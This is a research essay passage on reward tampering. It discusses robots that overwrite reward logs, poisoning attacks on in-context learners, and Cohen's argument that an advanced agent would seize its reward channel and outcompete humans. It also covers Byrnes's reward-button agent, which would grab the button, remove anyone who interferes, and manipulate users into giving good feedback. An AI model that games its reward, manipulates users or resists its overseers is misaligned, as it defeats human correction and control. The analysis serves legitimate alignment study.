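*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) was an early application to language models, outside games. It used a reward model, an external learned scorer, to rate pieces of training text, and put a control token for "good" or "bad" in front of each piece. The language model learned to predict text given its label, and users then asked for text labelled good. This cut the rate of undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. The label works like a target return with two possible values, and as with the decision transformer, the bad examples stay in the training data under their own label.

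Much of the later work does not tell the policy which return to reach. Russo describes a technique, now a core part of language model training, in which developers generate many answers, keep those with a high reward and train the model to imitate them. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, used it to stabilise reinforcement learning. This is also conditioning on success, but the developers fix the target during training, and the finished model has no input for requesting a lower reward.

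Text generation has one less source of luck, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. But the score can still be wrong. If a reward model overrates flattery, flattering answers get the label "good" or pass the filter, and the language model learns to produce them.

### When only tampering earned the requested return

The same thing can happen with tampering. Suppose a tidying robot has 1,000 recorded episodes. In 600, it tidied every room and the log shows a return of 10. In 399, it tidied half the rooms and the log shows a return of 5. In the remaining one, it overwrote the log, which then showed 50. A policy that fits these data exactly will tidy every room when asked for a return of 10 and overwrite the log when asked for 50.

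With a target of 50, this policy gives up the task for reward, as Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires. With a target of 10 and the same weights, the robot tidies and never touches the log. Whether the definition applies therefore depends on the target the user enters, and the usual advice is to enter a high one. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes setting the input to the maximum reward to get the best action. Chen and colleagues warned that malicious actors could design the rewards in a dataset so that a request for a high return produces unintended behaviour.

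Conditioning on success leads to tampering more slowly. If each episode counts as a success with probability return/50, tampering always succeeds, full tidying succeeds 20 per cent of the time and half tidying 10 per cent. One round of imitating successes raises the share of tampering from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. If each new policy collects the data for the next round, the share reaches 50 per cent after four rounds and 96 per cent after six.

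Srivastava and colleagues' training program has a similar weakness, because it stores the episodes with the highest returns and uses them to set its next targets. If the top ten episodes consist of nine with a return of 10 and one in which the robot got 50 by overwriting the log, their average is 14 and their standard deviation is 12, so the next targets lie between 14 and 26, which is more than the robot can earn by tidying. If one of these targets leads the robot to overwrite the log again, a second episode with a return of 50 enters the store and the targets rise again.

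If a policy's data contain no tampering, it has no example of tampering to copy, and a target of 50 would lie outside the data. Because the policy fails to stitch episodes together, it is also less likely than MuZero to combine steps from separate recordings into a new route to the log. Given a target of 50, it might tidy as usual or act erratically. The Seaquest result shows that it might also find a way to earn more than any recorded episode did. If the network had learned from other sources how computers store scores, that way could involve tampering with the log.

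Developers could reduce the risk by removing tampering episodes from the data, but they would have to recognise tampering in episodes with high logged returns. They could also avoid requesting more than the agent can achieve without tampering, which requires knowing the highest return it can reach that way.

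## What changes when the agent sees its past rewards?

A return-conditioned policy gets information about past rewards only through its shrinking target. Meta-reinforcement learning trains one policy on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones, and includes past rewards in the policy's input. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) present nearly the same design.

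### A second learner inside the policy

In RL², the policy is a recurrent network, whose memory is a set of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next. The network receives the current state of the environment, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The training program draws a task at random, runs the policy on it for several episodes, and then draws another. It keeps the hidden state between episodes of the same task and resets it when the task changes. A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights to increase the total reward across all the episodes of a task.

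After training, the researchers freeze the weights, but the policy can still get better at a new task because each reward changes the hidden state, which affects the next action. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the hidden-state changes as fast adaptation. Because the training objective spans several episodes, training also favors early exploration. In a maze with a hidden target, for example, the best strategy is to search during the first episode and go straight to the target in later ones.

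Turner's scope note, as worded, covers agents that see their past rewards. In these agents, however, the reward both sets the size of the weight update, as in REINFORCE, and serves as an observation that helps determine the next action.

### A bandit with two arms

In a bandit task, an agent chooses among several arms, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, the other gives 1 with probability 0.2, and the program shuffles their positions before each episode. A policy that doesn't receive its past rewards as input averages 0.5 per pull whatever it chooses, because each position is equally likely to hold the better arm.

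A policy that sees its last action and reward also averages 0.5 on the first pull. But if the left arm pays, the probability that it is the good arm rises to 0.8; if it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.2. A policy that repeats an arm that pays and switches when it doesn't therefore chooses the good arm on its second pull 80 per cent of the time, earning 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average.

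A policy with a longer memory can do better by adding up the evidence for each arm and choosing the arm with more. A win on the left and a loss on the right both count as evidence for the left arm. By the tenth pull the policy picks the good arm 98 per cent of the time, and its average reward per pull over 100 pulls is 0.79.

Duan and colleagues also tested their agents on harder versions, in which each arm's probability of reward could be anything from 0 to 1. With five arms and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 and RL² earned 78.7, about the same as the 78.3 earned by the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not the network's capacity.

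When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, the agent's performance dropped to chance on every bandit task, including one where the arms gave rewards with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Why training favours a policy that reads reward

Suppose a policy for the two-armed bandit has one weight for going left and another for repeating an action that was just rewarded. Over many episodes, left and right give the same average reward, so the updates don't consistently raise or lower the first weight. After a rewarded action, repeating it gives an average reward of 0.68 and switching gives 0.32, so the updates raise the second weight. In the toy version of CoinRun, by contrast, training could not favour either weight.

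This weakens Turner's comparison of reward with blue walls, since wall colour would not help a policy find the good arm. In some tasks, a policy could ignore its rewards and follow another cue, such as a lamp that always lights up above the good arm. But if one task has a lamp, another has a sound and a third has neither, only the reward input identifies good actions in all three.

A policy that takes past rewards as input is arguably the clearest case of a learned policy following a representation of reward. Those rewards affect its choices while it acts, even after training ends. With frozen weights, REINFORCE and Q-learning agents keep tidying after the reward stops, but a recurrent policy trained on tasks with changing rewards could respond to the zero rewards by changing its behavior.

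Such a policy could also learn tampering faster. If a robot accidentally overwrote its reward log and then received a reward input of 50, it could overwrite the log again on the next step without any change to its weights. Whether it would do so depends on how it generalises to a number far outside the range it saw in training.

### Reward as evidence about the task

The reply to this argument is that the policy may use the reward input only as evidence about which task it faces, and would discount a reading it knew to be false. One experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that even a small reward can be useful, because it can tell the agent where to find a larger one. Of 11 arms, one gives a reward of 5 and nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and ten times that reward is the number of the arm that gives 5. Each episode lasts five pulls.

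The trained agent pulls the eleventh arm first, although that arm pays 0.55 on average and the other ten average 1.4. It uses the payout to identify the arm that pays 5, and for the rest of the episode it pulls that arm. After a payout of 0.2 it pulls arm 2, and after a payout of 1 it pulls arm 10. The higher payout doesn't make it more likely to pull the eleventh arm again.

In another task, the agent's first choice usually led to one of two places and sometimes to the other. One place paid 90 per cent of the time and the other paid 10 per cent. When a rare transition took the agent to a place where it received a reward, it tended to switch to the action that usually led there and not to repeat the action it had just taken. (Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern of choices has other possible explanations.)

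Both agents use reward as evidence, but they use that evidence to collect more reward. In the 11-arm task, the agent gives up 0.85 on the first pull and earns 5 on each of the next four. So the reply rules out a habit of repeating whatever produced a high reward, but not an agent that uses past rewards to work out how to get future ones.

Neuroscientists similarly distinguish learning from reward from inferring something from it. On the standard account, dopamine strengthens the connections behind rewarded actions. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that this slow process creates a second learning algorithm, which runs in the activity of the prefrontal cortex. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, subjects used rewards to infer which option was currently being rewarded.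 Experiments that manipulated dopamine with light indicated that dopamine did not cause these changes of belief.

### Showing the agent a false reading

A false reward reading could distinguish a policy that follows the number from one that uses it as evidence. Suppose the agent pulls the right arm and earns 0, but its input shows 1. If the agent can't tell that the reading is false, both kinds of policy will tend to pull the right arm again, so the test needs a signal the agent understands, such as a lamp that marks false readings. When the lamp is on, a policy that follows the number would still return to the right arm, while one that uses it as evidence would ignore the reading.

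How the agent learns the meaning of the lamp matters. If training includes marked readings but updates the policy using the true rewards, it directly trains the policy to ignore those readings. A more informative test would use a kind of false reading that the agent can recognize but was never trained on. Even then, ignoring the reading would not prove that the agent cares about the task, because an agent that wanted a high number in the official record would also ignore a display that didn't match the record.

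Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, ran a version without the lamp. They used a decision-pretrained transformer, a network that reads a record of past actions and rewards and predicts the best action. On bandits with five arms, an attacker could alter the reading on 40 per cent of the pulls. Corruption on that scale can make a worse arm look better. In the two-armed example, if every altered reading showed 0 for the good arm and 1 for the bad one, the good arm would appear to give a reward 48 per cent of the time and the bad arm 52 per cent.

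The researchers trained the attackers to lower the agent's true reward and trained a second version of the agent on the corrupted readings. They measured regret, the reward lost over 500 pulls compared with always choosing the best arm. For comparison, they ran Thompson sampling, a standard hand-written method that uses its readings as if they were accurate.

| Agent | True readings | Attacker trained against this agent | Random corruption |
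|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on true readings | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Transformer also trained under attack | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |

The second transformer had learned to discount the kind of readings its attackers produced, but not to distrust readings in general, since it did no better than the first under random corruption. An attacker that adapted to the agent's behaviour during the episode raised the agent's regret to 88.1, but training against such attackers reduced it to 37.1.

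These results show that a network can learn to treat reward as unreliable evidence when its training requires it. They are weaker evidence about RL², because both transformers learned from labels that gave the truly best action, so nothing in their training favored seeking reward. Sasnauskas and colleagues also never marked which readings were false, so the first transformer's losses don't show that it would have followed a reading marked as false.

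### From copied learning to language models

A network does *in-context reinforcement learning* when it improves by reading its earlier attempts and their rewards, while its weights stay fixed. The term comes from Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded the whole learning histories of reinforcement learning agents on many tasks and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. To predict well, the transformer has to continue the improvement in that history. On new tasks it improved over successive episodes and needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) notes that it does this without the target return that a decision transformer receives.

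In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on ordinary language models. Each prompt contained the task and the model's earlier answers, with a number labelled "Reward" after each answer or step that received one. It also contained an instruction either to try something different or to build on the answers with the highest rewards.

One test was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. Under a separate prompt, the same model scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24, and these scores served as the rewards. The model found a correct answer to 90 per cent of the problems. Independent attempts solved 49 per cent, even with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answers in words,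 solved 47 per cent, and Reflexion, in which it writes notes on its failures, solved 44 per cent.

The method also raised the open model Qwen3-32B's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 22.5 to 46.7 per cent. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, the method reached 80 per cent, less than Self-Refine's 83.3. With Phi-4, another open model, it only equalled Reflexion on two mathematics competitions.

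Song and colleagues give two reasons to think that the rewards themselves mattered. First, performance fell when they set every reward to 0. Second, they studied the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on. Attention to an answer was correlated with its reward in 29 per cent of the heads they examined, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. This correlation shows that the model's attention varies with reward, but it doesn't establish that the rewards change the model's answers.

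### Where language models failed to use the rewards

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of seeing past rewards. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts with true rewards, flipped rewards that made the best attempt look worst, random rewards, or no rewards. The tasks were two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. The model improved with practice by almost the same amount in every condition, though on the programming problems it did slightly worse with flipped rewards than with true ones.

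In a second experiment, the researchers showed six models the same five attempts under each condition, for 360 combinations of model and problem. True rewards worked better than independent attempts, flipped rewards and random rewards in only 14 combinations (3.9 per cent). In another 133, the model improved, but at least one kind of false reward worked as well as the true one. In the other 213, it didn't improve. The count of 14 may understate the effect of reward, because the researchers treated ties as evidence that the rewards didn't matter.

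They then measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced programs from its prompt. With ten earlier attempts in the prompt and no rewards, 34.3 per cent of its new programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3 per cent when it saw only the problem. For the best and worst of the ten, the figures were:

| What the prompt contains | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
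| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change goes in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, so the rewards do affect the model's output, but the effect is small. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt, with its reward unchanged, raised its share from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent. The model produced the worst attempt more than three times as often when it had seen that attempt, even with a low reward attached, as when it had not. Explicitly telling the model to try a different direction barely reduced copying.

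The models seem to have learned mostly from seeing attempts at the right problem. On one set of programming problems, showing the models attempts with shuffled lines helped about as much as showing them intact ones, while showing them attempts at a different problem halved the score. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this learning is closer to ordinary learning from examples in a prompt than to reinforcement learning.

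Differences in design may explain part of the conflict with Song and colleagues. Setting all rewards to 0 marks every attempt as a failure, which isn't the same as removing the rewards. In the Game of 24, the scores also marked individual steps as hopeless or promising, whereas a program received one score for the whole attempt. Song and colleagues put as many earlier attempts in the prompt as would fit, while Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten. Neither difference clearly accounts for ScienceWorld, where both teams tested the effect of reward, with different models, and got different results. Song and colleagues note that in earlier work on bandit tasks, language models often needed outside help and still did worse than standard algorithms.

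The models responded weakly to the flipped rewards, but this doesn't show that they detected the rewards were false, because they responded almost as weakly to true ones. An RL² agent performs at chance without its reward input, whereas these models improved without any rewards, so most of their improvement must have come from something else. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained specifically to use rewards in their context, and they expect the latter may behave differently.

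## Does predicted reward stand for the signal or for what was rewarded?

Suppose a robot paints boxes, and a counter on the wall shows 1 when the robot finishes a box. The training program reads the counter and records the number as the reward. In every training episode, the robot paints a box and the counter shows 1. Its reward predictor may have learned to recognise either painted boxes or a counter that shows 1. Either predictor would get every recorded reward right, so the training error doesn't show which one the robot learned.

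Among the plans open to the robot, the two predictors disagree only about setting the counter by hand. If painting takes three steps, setting the counter takes one, and the discount factor is 0.9, they value the plans as follows:

| Plan | Predictor that tracks the box | Predictor that tracks the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the box | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Set the counter to 1 and leave the box bare | 0 | 1 |

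A planner paints if it uses the box predictor and tampers if it uses the counter predictor. More training of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the two predictors. Someone who starts out thinking the box predictor is nine times as likely as the other should still think so after a million episodes.

A network can also learn a mixture. Suppose it predicts reward as w₁ × (1 if the box is painted, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (the number on the counter), with both weights starting at 0. Both inputs are 1 in every episode, so the weights rise together and stop at 0.5 each. The network then predicts 0.5 for setting the counter to 1, which is less than 0.81, so the robot paints. But if the counter can go up to 10, the network predicts 5 for setting it to 10, and the robot tampers.

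Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives a similar example. The designers want an apricot on a plate, but the agent receives only a camera image and a reward from a person with a button. Another possibility here is that a predictor might track the camera's picture of an apricot.

### Agents that maximise the signal by definition

The oldest theory of tampering concerns agents built to maximise the recorded reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives each environment a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. In the reinforcement-learning version, utility is the reward that arrives with each observation.

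Ring and Orseau gave the agent access to a *delusion box*, a device that can rewrite its observations before they reach it. Let p be the agent's probability that the device exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the device to show a reward of 1 is worth at least p, even if the agent gets nothing when the device turns out not to exist. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without the device. The agent therefore uses the device at the latest when

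p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.6, the agent uses the device by the time it is 71 per cent sure that the device exists. The bounds are crude, so it might use the device when it is much less sure.

*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, calls tampering "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward. The theory defines utility as the observed number, so it assumes from the start that the agent pursues that number, and we can't infer from it whether a trained predictor would do the same. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to think the device probably exists.

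Their other agents show that replacing reward with a goal doesn't always stop an agent from using the device. One agent receives utility when its observations pass a test, and it also uses the device whenever it can fake those observations quickly enough. A robot whose goal is an image of a painted box could satisfy that goal with a photograph. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid using the device constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

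Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0. The best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact, because the device already supplies full reward and only replacement can reduce it.

### Would an advanced agent test both readings?

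Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would consider both readings of its reward and find out which was right. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the digits and passes the number to the agent. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent could make the two numbers differ by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

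In a comment on the argument, Cohen says that advanced agents will probably have to test rival hypotheses about which events lead to reward, because they would otherwise fail at some tasks. If the agent runs the test with the paper, the result will favor the camera hypothesis. More generally, the hypothesis that reward is whatever gets recorded can never be wrong.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the painting robot earns a reward of 1 an hour and estimates a 1 per cent chance that setting the counter would earn it 10 an hour. It can find out by giving up an hour of painting. Over 1,000 hours, painting alone earns 1,000, while trying the counter first earns an expected 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 999, or about 1,089. Over ten hours, painting alone earns 10, while trying the counter first earns an expected 9.91. The test is worthwhile only if the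 robot plans for more than 11 hours. One of the remedies discussed in the interview is therefore to build *myopic* agents, which optimize only for reward in the near future.

Cohen counts six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Each of them is open to objection:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. Current planning agents may not. MuZero's hidden state can leave out the counter if the counter never affects its predictions. This objection gets weaker as agents acquire more general knowledge.
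2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly. Many trained agents explore only through random variation in their actions, or stop exploring once training ends.
3. The agent has no strong bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from the state of the world and not from the reading. Training could create such a bias if the agent learned about boxes long before it learned about counters. Cohen's point about failing at tasks is a partial answer, because an agent that couldn't give up its first idea about where reward comes from would do badly when that idea was wrong.
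4. The test is cheap. Developers can make it expensive. If a failed attempt to set the counter ended the robot's work for good, trying it would have an expected total of 100 over 1,000 hours, against 1,000 for painting.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough ways to act can probably manage it. This depends on the access it has. A program that can only output chess moves has few ways to get control of its reward.
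6. An advanced agent will beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. Its opponents might include other advanced systems, and people could decide not to deploy it.

The argument needs the last two assumptions to get from tampering to catastrophe. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy and leave none for growing food. Someone could accept the argument for tampering and still doubt that it would lead to catastrophe.

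More basically, the calculation for the painting robot assumes that it wants reward, whatever the source of reward turns out to be. A robot that wants painted boxes would lose an hour of painting to the test and gain nothing, whatever the result. Cohen's description of reinforcement learning makes the same assumption, since his agent learns to predict reward and then chooses actions to maximise it. That description fits planning with predicted reward reasonably well, but it fits REINFORCE poorly because REINFORCE makes no predictions. Even a planner such as MuZero doesn't deliberately run experiments to find out what its reward predictor ought to have learned.

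### Judging the future by present standards

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a design principle for removing the incentive to tamper, called current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function). The agent predicts the future under each plan as usual, but scores the predicted future with the reward function it has now.

For example, the robot's reward function might be a file that awards 1 for each painted box, and the robot might be able to edit it to award 100 for each bare box. An agent that predicted its future rewards would expect a stream of 100s and make the edit. An agent that follows the principle would score the same future with the current file, find no painted boxes, and give the plan a 0.

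This protects the function but not its inputs. If the file awards 1 whenever the counter shows 1, a future where the robot has set the counter to 1 by hand still scores 1. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal diagrams in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward process.

Scoring the world directly would deal with the inputs. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways to value an action a:

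Reward agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

Utility agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

Here s is the resulting state of the world, r is the reward the sensor reports, and u is a function that rates states. The utility agent's formula has no reward term, so the agent gains nothing by altering the sensor. Everitt and Hutter credit Bill Hibbard with this argument. But someone has to write u, which is hard for a goal such as making people happy, and harder when the agent represents the world as a mass of numbers its designers can't read.

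Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent could instead be uncertain about u and learn it from observation. The agent may then arrange its observations to support a function that is easy to satisfy, which is the same problem in another form. It could avoid this by always maximising its current best estimate of u. But Everitt and Hutter point out that it would then have a reason to avoid learning, because if its estimate changed, it would later work towards something else. In the extreme case, it would remove its own ability to learn.

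### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, treats each reward as evidence about u and restricts how the agent may influence that evidence. The agent predicts rewards in two ways. It uses its model of the world to calculate how likely the sensor is to report r in state s, and its beliefs about u to calculate how likely u is to assign r to s. It may take an action only if these two probabilities agree for every reward and every state the action could lead to.

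Their example is a chess agent that isn't sure whether it ought to win. It gives probability 2/3 to a function that rates losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that rates losing at +1. Both functions rate a neutral position at 0. Without the restriction, the agent's best plan is to rewire the sensor so that it always reports 1, then lose on purpose. A report of 1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1.

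The restriction blocks this plan because the rewired sensor is certain to report 1, while a loss has only a 1/3 chance of being worth 1. If the agent loses with the sensor intact, the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for permitted actions, the value depends only on the state and the agent's current beliefs about u. The agent still learns from the reports it gets, but it can't pick an action in order to steer its beliefs in a particular direction.

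They tested the idea in a toy world with five situations, four sensor settings and rewards from −3 to 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor worked properly.

However, the restricted agent needed beliefs about u that matched its model of the sensor whenever the sensor was accurate. It worked these out from two well-chosen states in which the researchers knew the sensor was accurate. The painting robot's developers would also need some cases in which they were sure the counter was accurate, and a list of candidate functions that included the right one. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

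*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* goes further and removes the reward from the agent's observations. The agent can estimate its reward only by running an experiment, which may take substantial resources.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies the idea of reward as evidence to human minds. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the same number that it should maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people, the learning signal and the goal are different. In his account, innate signals, such as the response to high-calorie food, are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and the mind tries to obtain basic value rather than the signal. He compares this with vision, where a signal from the retina gives us information about an object's distance, and we represent the distance rather than the signal.

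On this account, an agent that knows a reward signal came from pressing a button can discount it, as a person can discount an optical illusion they recognize. A rational agent of this kind wouldn't tamper with the signal, because doing so would only mislead it about what it wants.

De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary temporal-difference learning can still learn the right values under standard assumptions, as long as the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value is healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. The robot's counter would do no lasting harm if it sometimes missed a box and just as often counted one twice, but if it always counted half-painted boxes, the robot would learn to stop halfway.

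The account explains how an agent could treat reward as evidence, but it gives no reason to expect that training would produce such an agent. An ordinary temporal-difference update uses the recorded number whether or not it is accurate. If the robot set the counter once, its value estimate for doing so would rise, unless some other part of the agent detected that the reading was false and stopped the update.

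### What a planner with a learned value function wants

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns in the way he thinks the brain does, takes a position between Turner's and Cohen's. He considers actor-critic agents that plan with a learned model of the world. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he stresses that such an agent can't use the true reward function to evaluate a plan it hasn't carried out. It learns about reward only from rewards it has received, and it chooses plans that its learned functions currently rate highly. An update corrects those functions after the agent has acted.

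Such an agent is usually trying to do something, but Byrnes thinks it is generally not trying to maximise the reward signal. When a reward is surprising, the update credits whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. That might sometimes be the reward signal itself, but more often it will be food, a friend or a painted box. He therefore distinguishes a weak drive to tamper, where the agent wants higher reward other things being equal, from a strong one, where it wants only higher reward. If either appears, he expects it to be the weak drive, which he thinks nearly all people have.

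Byrnes lists three things that affect whether the drive appears, including timing and a possible bias towards simple functions of the senses over abstract ideas. Credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the surprise, and the agent notices the reward signal too late for the signal to get that credit. Byrnes says he is still confused about how the bias works, but for the robot it could favour the counter, since a number on a display is easier to recognise than a properly painted box.

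He calls the remaining one "finders keepers". Once something predicts a reward correctly, there is no prediction error left, so nothing else gets credit. This can greatly change what the weighted-sum predictor learns. Suppose the developers hide the counter early in training, until w₁ reaches 1. When they uncover it, the prediction is already correct, so the error is 0 and w₂ stays at 0. The predictor now gives 0 for setting the counter to 10, whereas the one trained with both visible from the beginning gave 5, even though the recorded rewards are the same and only the order of learning differs.

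Byrnes also argues that a value function can override reward. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he notes that people sometimes change their own rewards to match their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An AI that did the same could be hard to control, because its developers would no longer know what it was learning from its reward function.

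### The reward button

Although he doesn't think that wanting reward is automatic, Byrnes believes that developers could deliberately train an agent to want something very close to it. In *Reward button alignment*, he describes an agent whose reward comes from a button on the wall, and sets out what the developers would have to do:

- let the agent understand the world fairly well first;
- remove or weaken its other sources of reward;
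- let it see the button, for example by video, and press it a few times;
- keep their promises about when they will press it.

The button press is easy to notice and comes immediately before the reward, so it gets the credit. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough, just as one good meal can make someone plan to return to a restaurant. The developers could then offer to press the button in exchange for work. In his example, they give the agent an account holding $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it, after a further year of checks for anything illegal.

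He calls this a terrible plan, because an agent that wants the button pressed would take control of the button as soon as it could, and would probably want to get rid of anyone who might interfere. He also points out that wanting the button pressed differs from wanting reward, just as a hungry person's desire to eat isn't a desire for the reward that eating leads to. Such an agent might guard the button but have no interest in opening the wall and connecting the wires.

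A commenter asked how this fits with Turner's essay, in which a robot rewarded for putting away trash comes to value tidiness and leaves the button alone. Byrnes gave two answers. First, Turner was probably thinking mostly of model-free methods such as PPO, while Byrnes has planning agents in mind. Second, Byrnes claims only that developers can make an agent want the button pressed if they follow his instructions, which is consistent with Turner's view that this isn't inevitable.

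Byrnes also describes a setup that would give a different result. The developers hide the button, pause the agent after each email it sends, score the email and then deliver the reward, so the agent never sees a press. He says sending a good email would then feel satisfying to the agent. This is the closest his account comes to Turner's robot, but it doesn't reassure him, because he expects the agent to learn to value seeming to do the task and to avoid getting caught, since the rewards actually depend on those.

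### Does the attachment to the button last?

Some commenters on *Reward button alignment* doubt that an agent would keep wanting the same thing as it became more capable. One pointed out that addicts often want to stop wanting their drug, or want a better one. A more intelligent agent might likewise treat its desire for the button as foreign and remove it, or come to want something that only resembles a press. Byrnes replied that addicts have competing desires, which his procedure removes beforehand. He also assumes that the agent keeps learning, so if it went after other red buttons, it would get no reward and lose interest in them.

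Another commenter asked what would happen once the agent reflected on its own values. To estimate whether a plan will lead to a button press, the value function might come to rate many other things highly, such as gaining knowledge or resources. On reflection, the agent might endorse some of these for their own sake, as well as the button.

More knowledge could also move the agent's aim closer to the record. An agent that understood very little might be satisfied with a video of someone pressing the button. With more understanding, it would want a real press. With more still, it would know that the button matters only because of a wire behind it, and it isn't obvious why it would then keep aiming for the press rather than for something closer to the record.

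Byrnes's account does provide a reason. The agent evaluates the plan of connecting the wires with its present value function, which has never been updated by a reward for doing so. The agent may know that connecting the wires would produce reward, but this doesn't by itself make the plan attractive, just as knowing how heroin works doesn't make people want it. So the agent could learn all about the wires and stay attached to the button. But if it connected them once, the reward would update its value function, it would want to do it again, and it might lose its attachment to the button.

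This relies on a clean separation between what the agent knows and what it values, but a value function is a learned function of the agent's world model and has to extrapolate to plans the agent has never tried. If it has learned to rate plans partly by how much reward the model predicts for them, a better model will lead it to rate touching the wires highly before anyone has done so. Byrnes thinks the agent probably wouldn't want reward as such, but he doesn't rule it out. His evidence comes mostly from people, who have other drives that give them reasons to avoid drugs, and an agent trained only on a button would lack those reasons.

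### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

The same ambiguity arises in a current proposal for general-purpose AI. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that future agents will learn mostly from their own experience. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes their plan for rewards. The rewards would come from measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would select and combine these quantities to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust over time based on the user's satisfaction.

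Byrnes objects that none of these quantities is what the user wants. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. In his view, the adjustable network doesn't help if every reward function it could select has some flaw of this kind.

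Silver said on a podcast that a system which responded to people's distress would change course before it covered the world in paperclips, though he added that he didn't claim to have the answers. Feedback can separate the two readings. If the agent shakes the tracker and the user complains, the network can stop rewarding steps that come without a matching heart rate, and a predictor that tracked only the steps will then make errors. Byrnes accepts that this sort of correction works well for now, but he expects it to fail once agents can foresee it and plan around it.

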